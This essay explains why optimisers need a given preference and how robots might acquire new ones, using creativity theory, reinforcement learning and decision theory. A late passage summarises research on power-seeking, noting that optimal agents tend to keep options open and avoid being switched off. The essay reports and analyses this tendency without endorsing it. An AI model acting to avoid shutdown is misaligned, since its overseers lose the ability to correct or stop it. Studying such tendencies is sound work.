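# Human creativity and algorithmic optimisation: why algorithms need a given preference and how robots might acquire interesting ones

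## What do optimisation, preference and creativity mean?

Optimisation means choosing from a set of options by a ranking. A route planner, for instance, ranks the roads between two towns by travel time and returns the fastest. Creativity, in the definition most common in psychology, means producing something both new and valuable. Both involve searching through possibilities, and both need a standard for telling better from worse. They seem to differ in where that standard comes from. The route planner's programmer chose travel time, and planning more routes will not produce a reason to prefer the coast road. But people do come to prefer the coast road, sometimes halfway through the drive. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have all studied how that happens and whether a machine could do something similar.

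A robot with one arm and a camera can serve as an example. It is alone at a table with a wooden cube, a bell and a television showing random noise. The cube slides and tips over in ways the robot could learn to predict. The bell rings when something hits it. The television never shows the same picture twice, and the last picture doesn't help in predicting the next. Nobody has given the robot a task. What it does, if anything, depends on what its builders put into it.

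### Preferences, objectives, rewards and goals

A preference is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse. It may be written down or implicit in how a system works. For example, a plant's growth toward a window implies a ranking of bright places above dark ones. A given preference is one that comes from outside the process that uses it, such as from a designer, evolution or training.

An objective is a preference in a form an algorithm can use, such as a score, a reward or (where lower is better) a loss. There is an exact condition for a score to represent a preference. Bhattacharjya, in *Preference Models for Creative Artifacts and Systems*, states it for a value function v: v(x) ≥ v(y) if and only if the evaluator likes x at least as much as y. This requires that the evaluator can compare any two options and does not go round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The optimiser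 then looks for an option x* in the available set such that v(x*) ≥ v(x) for every x in the set. Only the order matters, so doubling every score leaves the winner where it was. (Once outcomes are uncertain the sizes matter too, because a small chance of something very good has to compete with a near-certainty of something decent.)

People can make mistakes when they turn a preference into an objective. Somebody who likes a tidy table might score a robot by how few objects its camera sees. The robot could then get a perfect score by sweeping everything, including the television, onto the floor.

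A goal is more specific than a preference. It is one particular outcome that an agent tries to bring about, such as a cube standing on top of a television. People want some things for themselves and others only as means. Someone who wants a train ticket usually wants it to get somewhere, and loses interest in it when a friend offers a lift. Likewise, a robot may try to get a cube next to a bell only because that makes the bell easy to ring. If an agent drops a goal once it no longer serves something else, the goal was a means. Because new goals can be means, a machine can acquire hundreds of them without changing what it ultimately prefers.

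Much of the research on curious robots uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo set out the standard mathematics in *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework*. At time t the world is in a state sₜ (the positions of the arm, the cube and the bell), and the agent takes an action aₜ (a push to the left). The world moves to a new state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives a reward rₜ₊₁, a number that a reward function computes from the old state, the action and the new state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The problem is to find a policy that collects as much future reward as possible, and several policies may tie for best. If a designer sets the reward to 1 whenever the bell rings and 0 otherwise, learning gradually shifts the policy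 toward pushes that ring the bell. Learning doesn't change the reward function, which is part of the problem's definition, and a robot without a task has not been given one.

### Creativity and its three kinds

*Creativity in a Nutshell*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, adds surprise to novelty and value as a condition for a creative idea. "New" can mean new in history or only new to the person who has the idea. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, without ever having read *Macbeth*. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to come up with it herself, and anyone who wants to know how minds produce ideas will care mostly about how she did it.

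The robot's television shows that novelty is not enough for creativity. Every frame is new to the robot and has never appeared before in history, but almost all of them are worthless. Kant had already recognised that there can be "original nonsense", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) recounts.

Boden then separates three kinds of creativity by how the surprise comes about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared an atom to the solar system. The other two depend on the idea of a conceptual space, which is a style of thinking and the rules for what belongs to it, such as the sonnet or tonal harmony. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules already allowed. Dickens did this when he described Scrooge with a long string of adjectives before "old sinner", which English grammar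 allows anyone to do. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have thoughts that were impossible in the old style. Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in its home key.

Researchers still use this scheme. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) assesses machine-made music by value, novelty and surprise, and *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) describes transformational creativity as the pinnacle of the three kinds. It classes move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as merely exploratory. That may undersell exploration, which can surprise experts even when the objective is fixed. Professional players found the move astonishing, though AlphaGo was still pursuing the objective its designers had set, winning the game.

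### What "valuable" assumes

Novelty and surprise depend on what someone has seen and expects, while value depends on what they care about. Including value in the definition of creativity therefore requires a standard that the definition doesn't specify. Boden acknowledges that values differ between cultures and change within them (her example is the beehive hairdo), and that even scientists cannot say precisely what makes a theory elegant. She concludes that many arguments about creativity are really disagreements about value.

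Boden's best evidence comes from programs that evolve pictures. Such a program randomly changes its own drawing rules, and a gallery visitor picks the most attractive results to breed from. Boden reports that the changes are relatively easy to make, but a person has to pick because aesthetic values are hard to state clearly enough for the program to apply. Where people can write the criteria down, as in a program for locating leaks in oil pipelines, the program can make the selection itself.

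People who agree on the criteria for creativity must still choose how to combine them. Bhattacharjya compares different ways of combining a score for novelty with a score for quality, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one judge gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and quality a weight of 0.3 and adds them, while another multiplies the two scores. A completely novel but worthless piece (novelty 1, quality 0) gets 0.7 from the first judge and 0 from the second. A piece with 0.5 on both criteria gets 0.5 from the first judge and 0.25 from the second. The judges therefore rank the two pieces in opposite orders, even though they agree on the novelty and quality of each.

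Some philosophers would leave value out of the definition of creativity. The usual example is an ingenious new method of torture, which seems creative but is certainly not good. Paisley Livingston replies that a creative thing need only be an effective means to its intended end, however bad that end is. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird answer with an elaborate torture device that kills its victims at once and so fails even its maker. They would still call it creative, provided it is new and came about in the right way. They may well be right about the word, but that matters less here, because the maker presumably chose each part by some idea of what would work, so a standard guided the process even though the product did not meet it. Livingston's reply also takes the end for granted, and the end is what needs explaining.

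### Wiggins's framework

Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist who studies music, wanted a version of Boden's scheme precise enough for comparing one creative system with another. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, starts from a universe U of all possible concepts, finished and half-finished, including an empty one. Three separate sets of rules apply to it:

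- R defines the space. It gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, and the conceptual space C contains those that reach 0.5, so C = {c ∈ U : R(c) ≥ 0.5}.
- T defines the search, meaning how a particular creator gets from the concepts it already has to new ones.
- E defines the evaluation. It also gives each concept a number between 0 and 1, for how good it is.

A run begins with the empty concept, applies T repeatedly (T may use R and E) and keeps the results that E scores highly. Wiggins and Forth (2018), in *Computational Creativity and Live Algorithms*, illustrate this with the old exercise of harmonising German hymn tunes in the style of Bach. R determines what counts as a harmonisation of the tune. E scores Bach's versions above those of a first-year student. T is the method of finding a harmonisation, and it differs between the two, since Bach could more or less see a good one while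 the student has to work one out.

Separating the rules distinguishes cases that Boden's version treated as one. A concept can lie inside the space but be out of a creator's reach because T never leads to it. Changing T is then enough, and R can stay as it is. T can also produce concepts outside the space, which Wiggins calls aberration. If such a concept is valuable by E, it makes sense to widen R to include it. If it is not, the creator should adjust T.

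E also determines which changes to R and T are valuable. Wiggins treats transformational creativity as exploratory creativity among rule sets, in which the system searches through possible versions of R and T. A change is valuable if it allows at least one new concept that scores well under E. Boden's favourite example is Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a ring, made when chemists assumed that carbon atoms formed open chains. His proposal changed R, but chemists still judged theories by whether they explained the chemical data, and the ring did this better than the chains.

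So the most radical of Boden's three kinds can leave the standard unchanged. Luke and Cronin argue in *Transformation Is All You Need* that exploratory creativity is largely search or optimisation with some reward for diversity, and that transformational creativity is optimisation at the meta-level. They treat a change in the value function as something different, closer to accepting ideas one used to reject than to noticing ideas one had missed. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) use the same structure for a language-model program in *Universe of Thoughts*, dividing each problem into requirements that stay fixed and assumptions that the model may rewrite. One task is to design a traffic-control policy for a one-lane bridge. In its transformational mode, the program may rewrite assumptions about how people usually manage such a bridge, but it keeps only changes that preserve the original task.

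Wiggins asked in 2006 where new evaluation rules come from, but left the question to future work. In 2018, Wiggins and Forth wrote that they would expect E to be open to transformation too, and again postponed the formal treatment. A program can easily edit E, but deciding which edits are improvements requires another standard, which has a history of its own. In *Story Generation Driven by System-Modified Evaluation Validated by Human Judges*, Gervás and León describe a story generator that modifies its own evaluation rules. A panel of people rates the resulting stories, and the program learns from the ratings which modifications to keep, so the panel's standard guides how the program's standard changes.

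For the robot at the table, U contains everything its arm could do. R might exclude movements that would break the arm, T might consist of small variations on the last movement, and E is empty.

### Solutions, problems and standards

People who discuss creative machines often treat three questions as one: how to find a good solution, how to find a good problem, and how to acquire a new standard of what is good.

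The search for a solution starts with E already fixed. If the robot has to ring the bell without touching it, it may find that sliding the cube across the table works. This is entirely optimisation, even if the solution is new, clever and surprising to whoever set the task.

Finding a problem means deciding what to attempt. For example, the robot, left alone, might try to balance the cube on the bell. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) quotes Einstein and Infeld's view that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (Grace and Maher) points out that an ordinary generate-and-test program will not aim for a green artefact or a loud one unless its designer built greenness or loudness into the objective, whereas human designers find new problems about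 as often as new solutions. Choosing problems also requires a standard for what is worth attempting, but that standard need not change. A robot that prefers whatever improves its predictions could set itself a new problem every hour and still have the same preference after a year.

Acquiring a standard is different again. Suppose the robot rings the bell at first because it is learning how the bell behaves. Eventually it has nothing more to learn about the bell, yet it keeps ringing it in patterns and passes up chances to learn about the cube. Its preferences may have changed, or it may have liked the sound from the start and only now shows it. An observer would find it hard to tell which from the behaviour alone.

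In *Developing Creativity*, Jennings (2008) proposes conditions for "creative autonomy". The system must be able to evaluate a work without consulting anyone, and it must start and guide changes to its standards without being told when or how. Neither its evaluations nor the changes may be purely random. These conditions exclude a robot whose designer replaces its reward function and a robot that picks its tastes at random. Jennings does allow a system to begin with standards that a programmer supplied or that it learned from others, and to revise them in response to outside events.

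## Why does an optimiser need a preference, and what can it do without one?

Jennings allows a creative system to start from standards that someone else supplied. A short argument suggests that any optimiser has to start that way:

1. An optimiser looks for the best available option, and an option is only best according to some ranking.
2. Facts about the options, and predictions of what each would lead to, are compatible with every ranking of them.
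3. So the ranking has to come from somewhere other than the optimiser's facts and predictions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose the robot at the table has learned to predict the results of its movements perfectly. It knows how to put the cube on top of the television, ring the bell and leave everything as it is. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes without ties. The table of these rankings gives 2 points to the best outcome in each, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst.

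| Ranking, best first | Cube on television | Bell rings | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube, bell, nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cube, nothing, bell | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| bell, cube, nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| bell, nothing, cube | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| nothing, cube, bell | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| nothing, bell, cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the robot's predictions rules out any of the six rankings. If it weights them equally, every outcome averages 1, and it has no reason either to move or to stay still. Any other three point values would also produce a tie, because each outcome comes top twice, middle twice and bottom twice. Unequal weights would break the tie, but then the weights would determine the robot's preference. Deleting a single row also breaks the tie. Without the first row, the averages become 0.8 for the cube, 1 for the bell and 1.2 for nothing, so a designer who rules out that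 ranking has built a robot that prefers to sit still.

The robot could also apply a rule to the facts, such as choosing whatever uses the least electricity, but that rule already ranks the outcomes. The facts only determine how much electricity each one uses.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the same point about human reasoning in 1983, in a passage that Spender (2024) quotes in *Simon and Knight*. People need two kinds of input to reason about what to do: facts about the world and "shoulds", or values to achieve. Anyone who tries to justify a should by logic needs another should as a premise. Someone might say that the robot should ring the bell because the bell calls its owner, and that it should call the owner because dinner is ready, but eventually they reach a should that they simply assume. (Simon thought that facts also rest on unproved assumptions.) Spender traces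 the idea to Simon's undergraduate paper on how Milwaukee divided scarce money between competing aims. Simon realised that officials' values determined what the facts meant for the decision.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems look like a mathematical version of this argument and rely on a similar symmetry, but they concern a different kind of ignorance.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider problems with a finite number of options and a finite number of possible scores. A function f gives each option its score. A search algorithm doesn't know f. It tries one option at a time, never the same one twice, and learns only the scores of the options it has tried. Its performance can be anything computed from those scores, such as the lowest so far. Wolpert and Macready prove that all such algorithms perform equally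 well on average over every possible f. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write this for two algorithms a and b as

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of scores that algorithm a finds on function f in m tries, and c is the performance measure. The δ is 1 if the performance equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm's performance equals k, and the two counts are equal for every k.

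Suppose three buttons hide the scores 2, 1 and 0 in an unknown order. Whatever order the robot presses them in, it needs two presses on average to find the 2. Clever algorithms do no better than random ones. They don't even beat algorithms designed to fail. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if the aim is a low score, an algorithm that heads for high scores has wins and losses against a sensible one that balance out when weighted by size.

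Despite this result, some algorithms can be better than others at real problems. Igel and Toussaint explain that, for a set of equally likely functions, the result holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, which means that swapping the options' scores around always produces a function that is also in the set. The six rankings in the table meet this condition, but very few sets do. With three options and three possible scores, there are 27 functions and about 134 million non-empty sets of them, and by Igel and Toussaint's formula only 1,023 of those sets are closed. A limit on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring options is enough to break the condition, and physical tasks usually have such a limit, since a slightly harder push tends to send the cube slightly further. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that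 such theorems hold only in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert cautions that the existence of some structure in real problems doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm, as researchers have done over many years for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities).

The no-free-lunch theorems assume that there is a performance measure c, though it can be anything. Wolpert and Macready's searcher knows what would count as success but not where to find it, so more facts about the problem would help. The robot at the table, by contrast, may know exactly what every push will do and still have no c, and more facts about pushes will not give it one. So the theorems don't prove that an optimiser needs a given preference, and the many cases where they fail don't count against that claim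 either.

### Three objections

Many systems act without any objective. A robot that chooses its pushes by rolling dice still moves things around. A robot with the single rule "if the arm is left of the cube, move right" may shove the cube off the table without comparing any outcomes. The argument allows for this because it is only about finding the best option. Without an objective, though, the dice-rolling robot can't succeed or fail. Wolpert and Macready use random search as a benchmark that other algorithms ought to beat, but the experimenter supplies the measure for comparing them.

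Any behaviour can be described as having the objective of doing exactly what it does, so attributing that objective to the dice-rolling robot explains nothing. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint about defining goals by behaviour: intelligence then involves little more than carrying out the behaviour that defines the goal. A better sign of an implicit preference is that a system corrects for disturbances. A potted plant that has been turned around bends back toward the window, whereas the dice-rolling robot, if interrupted, just rolls again without correcting for the interruption.

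A predictor needs some measure of error, which Wolpert treats as the counterpart of the performance measure in search. This answers the objection that prediction and imitation seem to need no preference. Suppose the bell has rung 1, 1 and 10 seconds after the last three pushes, and the robot has to guess the next delay as a single number. The best guess for these data is 1 second if errors count in proportion to their size, and 4 seconds if they count by their square. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from somebody's choice of how to count errors.

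A predictor also needs assumptions about which patterns are likely. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One picks the method that best predicted held-back data, and the other picks the one that predicted it worst. The theorems give no formal reason to prefer the first scientist's choice without an assumption about which problems occur in the world, although nearly everybody would prefer it.

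A robot that predicts accurately still needs a way to choose an action. Engineers can provide one by having the robot do whatever it predicts a person would do. If the person likes ringing bells, the robot will ring the bell, even though nobody has written down that bells are good. So the objection is right that a preference need not be explicit. But the robot still got its preference from outside, from the person it imitates and from whoever chose that person.

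The last objection is that evolution gave people their basic drives, so people are no different from machines. This seems correct. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison in *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, likening a robot's built-in needs, such as keeping its battery charged, to drives that evolved in animals. But if people started with given preferences and became creative anyway, then being given a preference does not prevent a machine from becoming creative.

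Evolution also helps with Simon's regress by showing that the causal history of a preference can start with something that isn't a preference, even if the chain of justifications for it has no end. Animals that didn't want food left few descendants. This explains why the survivors want food, but it doesn't justify wanting it.

### Can a reward express every preference?

In reinforcement learning, the designer has to express a preference as a reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

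Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what a preference must be like for this to be true. They start with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent such a preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

- Completeness: the preference can compare any two gambles. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare fails this condition.
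- Transitivity: the preference doesn't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

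Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of choice under uncertainty. They guarantee that some utility function u gives the better gamble a higher expected value. That already yields a reward of a sort, since each new step can earn whatever it adds to u. But calculating it may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for that memory. For a step t followed by a history h it gives

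u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step. If history A has a utility of 3 and B has 1, and γ(t) is 0.5, then putting t in front of both reduces the gap from 2 to 1. It can close the gap completely, but it can never reverse it.

Ordinary preferences can violate this condition. Suppose a designer wants the robot to push the cube twice, in opposite directions. The first push then determines whether left or right ranks higher for the second, so no reward based only on the latest step can express what the designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already found tasks that no such reward can express, along with efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. The usual fix is to add information to the state, and in this example it is enough for the robot's observations to include the direction of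 its last push.

Limits on average risk violate independence. Suppose the designer wants the robot to ring the bell as often as possible while knocking the television at most once per session on average. Plan A gives 5 rings and 1 knock, and plan B gives 10 rings and 2 knocks. A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or does nothing. A then averages 2.5 rings and half a knock, while B averages 5 rings and 1 knock. Both are within the limit, so B is now better. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, even though many sensible safety rules are limits of this kind.

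People's choices also violate the conditions, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem is about goals, not how people behave when they pursue them. That is a reasonable answer for a designer who can revise a goal to meet the conditions before writing it down, but it helps less if the aim is to describe what people actually want.

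Even where the hypothesis holds, it starts from a preference. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward from a preference that meets the five conditions. The preference is defined without reference to the environment, and it can belong to a designer who sees things that the agent does not. The theorem is about translating preferences into rewards, so it doesn't help with acquiring a preference.

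### Preparing for unknown tasks

A designer may have a preference without knowing what it will require. A household robot, for example, might have a free day before its owner decides what to use it for. Baldassarre and colleagues describe a common way to formalise this. In an intrinsic phase the robot explores and practises with no assigned task. In an extrinsic phase people assign it tasks that it did not know about earlier, and they measure how well it does. The best result of the intrinsic phase is

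θ* = arg max_θ E_{g∼τ(g)} [ E_{π(a|s,g,θ)} R(g) ]

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the robot's controller. The policy π now depends on the robot's goal g as well as on the state, and R(g) is the reward for that goal. The inner average measures how well the robot does at one goal. The outer average runs over all the goals, each weighted by its probability under a distribution τ. The best controller has the highest overall average.

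Suppose the robot has ten hours to practise. It could learn to ring the bell, stack the cube or switch off the television. Each skill takes five hours to learn, and practising a skill for less time achieves nothing, so the robot can learn two. If the three tasks are equally likely, any two skills cover 2/3 of them, so the choice doesn't matter. If the probabilities are 0.6 for the bell, 0.3 for the cube and 0.1 for the television, the bell and the cube together cover 0.9 of the tasks, while the cube and the television cover only 0.4. Whether the robot spends its ten hours well therefore depends on τ.

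Giving every task equal probability is still a choice, because the probabilities depend on how somebody has counted the tasks. If the list has separate entries for ringing the bell once and ringing it twice, and one skill covers both, there are four tasks. The bell skill plus either other skill now covers 3/4 of them, and the pair without the bell covers half, although only the list has changed.

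Although τ is sometimes partly a forecast of what the owner will ask for, it also expresses a preference. Suppose the television is a fire hazard, so that switching it off matters ten times as much as the other tasks. Multiplying each probability by its importance gives 0.6 for the bell, 0.3 for the cube and 1.0 for the television, so the robot should now learn the bell and the television. A designer can write this into the formula by raising either R for the television or its share of τ, and the best controller is the same either way. Anyone who fills in τ and R is therefore deciding how much each goal matters, even if they treat all tasks as equally important or think they are only making a forecast.

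Baldassarre and colleagues worry that this kind of learning can be "too open", because a robot may spend a lot of time learning skills its users will never need. They propose giving the robot broad human purposes to work within.

### Exploring without a reward

Another approach is to learn enough about the environment to make any later task easy. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration this requires. Their agent first explores with no reward. It is then given a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from the data already collected.

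The agent explores by setting itself temporary targets. For each state and time step, it assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that step and 0 to everything else, then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It runs these policies at random, records what happens, and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Once it is given a real reward, the agent plans with those estimates. It can ignore states it could hardly ever reach, because the reward at any step is at most 1 and such rare visits add almost nothing to the average.

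Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the permitted shortfall from the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, the method needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S. If a designer divides the table into a grid with 100 places for the cube and 100 for the robot's hand, there are 10,000 states, and exploring without a reward could take around 10,000 times as much experience.

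The number of extra episodes needed to explore without a reward depends on what the designer knows. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an intermediate case in which the future reward will be one of N candidates. The number of episodes needed then grows in proportion to S and only with the logarithm of N, so a short list of candidates avoids most of the extra ones. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that no extra episodes are needed in linear Markov decision processes, where a fixed set of known features describes both how the world changes and the rewards.

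Reward-free exploration still has an objective, which is to collect enough data on every state that the agent can realistically reach. It also depends on a decision about what counts as a state. Even a black-and-white television picture of ten by ten dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms. A robot could not cover them all, so a sensible designer would leave the picture out of the state. The robot would then be unprepared for any task that involves the picture, so the designer is judging that no such task will matter.

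### Learning skills without a reward

A robot can use its free time to build a repertoire of behaviours instead of collecting data. A popular method gives the robot a code z and trains it to behave so differently under each code that an observer could identify the code from the states the robot visits. The robot might learn to push the cube to the left edge under one code and circle the bell under another. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

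In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) asked whether such skills are enough for any later task. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. These shares are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy is at a corner. Skills that maximise mutual information are also at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward.

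There are too many corners for the method to learn a skill for each. Under a mild condition that excludes coincidental ties, it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes only produces duplicates, and Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state example in which the method finds just two skills. A robot that only picks its best ready-made skill will therefore do badly on many rewards.

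Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that if the agent picks one of its skills at random, the average of the states it visits is the starting point with the smallest worst-case loss for learning an unknown task. The loss includes the reward the agent misses and a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The proof assumes an idealised learner that can directly adjust the time it spends in each state, without having to collect data or work out which changes in its controller would have that effect. They acknowledge that no practical learner works like that.

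Guarding against the worst case is also a standard, and it can rank options differently from averaging. In the ten-hour example, every pair of skills leaves one task undone, so all three pairs are equally useless in the worst case. But when we average with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one pair is clearly best.

### Keeping options open

Someone who doesn't know what they will want can try to avoid closing anything off. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways. He proved that such a person chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu M by

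V(M) = Σ_s max_{x∈M} u(x, s)

For each possible taste s, the formula takes the value of the item a person with that taste would pick from the menu, then adds up these values. The probability of each taste is already included in u.

Ahn and Sarver use the example of a person who isn't sure whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that the dish they turn out to want is worth 10 and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because the person will get the dish they want either way, so flexibility is worth 3. If the person is 90% sure of wanting salad, the salad restaurant is worth 9.4 and flexibility only 0.6, which may not justify a longer walk to the restaurant that serves both.

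Kreps's choices between menus cannot separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, much as τ and R can stand in for each other in the formula for unknown tasks. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) uses choices among a richer set of menus, which makes the list of possible tastes essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the cakes. Ahn and Sarver add information about what the person later picks, which separates likelihood from strength. This information can also reveal that someone has completely overlooked a taste, and so has left out something they will later want.

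The person in Kreps's model expects to want something later. If a robot has no possible future tastes to list, every menu of options is worth 0 to it, so it has no reason to keep the cube within reach.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known result about keeping options open in reinforcement learning. To illustrate it with the three outcomes at the table, suppose that turning left switches the robot off, so that nothing moves, while turning right lets it choose later between the cube and the bell. "Nothing" comes top in two of the six rankings, so turning left is best in those two and turning right is best in the other four. On the 2, 1, 0 scale each outcome averages 1, but the better of the cube and the bell averages 5/3, so the position with two outcomes left is favoured even though no single outcome is.

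Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can pick either of two places to stay has a power of 2/3. They prove that when the possibilities after one action include a copy of those after another, the action with more possibilities is optimal for most reward functions. Their results are strongest for an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent tends to avoid being switched off, because that would leave it in one state permanently. In Pac-Man, most reward functions would make it best to stay away from the ghosts, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

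The theorem requires a world with finitely many states and actions, and an agent that follows an optimal policy, which real systems rarely do in complicated environments. The possibilities must also match up as copies of each other, and irregular randomness can spoil the match. Turner and colleagues define "most" by shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. This treats all the versions alike, but designers choose rewards for a reason, and a designer who wants the robot to switch itself off can write a reward that makes it do so. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes the requirement of optimality and extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that someone can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a parameter.

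In both papers, each agent already has a preference, and it is the observer who doesn't know what it is. An agent that wants to ring the bell turns right because the bell is that way. The theorem doesn't imply that a robot with no preference has any reason to turn right. A designer can reward a robot for keeping its options open, as some do by using measures of "empowerment" for curious robots, but the designer has then given it a preference.

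## How do people come to want things they did not want before?

The diner in Kreps's model doesn't know whether they will want salad or steak, but they can list both tastes in advance. Some of the things people end up caring about most were never on such a list. A man who joins a choir because a friend needs a lift to rehearsals may, two years later, plan his working week around it. He may have acquired a new preference, or he may always have been disposed to enjoy singing and only now be good enough at it to find out.

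### Acting before knowing what one wants

The organisation theorist James March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, argues that every rational choice involves two guesses, one about what the action will lead to and one about what the person will want by then. March turned to the second guess after researchers had spent twenty years on the first. Their work on how people choose with limited knowledge became known as the theory of bounded rationality.

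Suppose a woman is considering a year of piano lessons. She thinks she has an 80% chance of learning to play simple pieces. Being able to play them is worth 1 to her now, but she sees a 30% chance that it will be worth 10 by next year. The lessons are worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 by her present taste, but 0.8 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.96 if she allows for the possible change in taste.

Kreps's model can handle this much, but it assumes that the possible tastes stay the same whatever menu the person picks, whereas the 30% depends on whether she takes the lessons. Once choices affect tastes, people can raise their score by changing what they want. A pill that made her love counting floor tiles might give her a score of 10 every day for much less effort than the piano. Most people would refuse the pill, so they must have some view about which preferences are worth having, and the calculation doesn't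 include that view.

March had already attacked the usual picture of choice in a 1971 essay, *The Technology of Foolishness*. NYU Stern's short summary, which has the same title, lists three "articles of faith" that he thought modern society held: people are supposed to start with goals and choose in order to achieve them, act consistently with their beliefs and roles, and calculate the effects of their actions instead of relying on intuition or tradition. March thought the first was often badly wrong as a description, because people develop goals by acting. Adults accept this about children. Parents take a reluctant child swimming because they expect the child to come to like it, but they would expect another adult to have a reason for swimming first.

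Someone who insists on having a good reason for everything can only serve the purposes they already have. As a remedy, March proposed play, which meant deliberately relaxing one's usual rules for a while to see what other rules would be like. He suggested treating goals as hypotheses, by acting for a time as if something mattered and then considering whether it does. He was lenient even towards hypocrites, because someone who professes better values than they live by may be trying those values out. *Toward a Technology of Foolishness* (Jacobs and Statler, 2021) draws on March's idea for business strategy, where managers could develop scenarios of the future through "serious play".

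However, the man in the choir has to test his hypothesis by noticing whether he enjoys singing, and that reaction is already a standard of sorts. March also did not want people to stop calculating. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his whole career that he thought organisations needed both rational procedures and "sensible foolishness".

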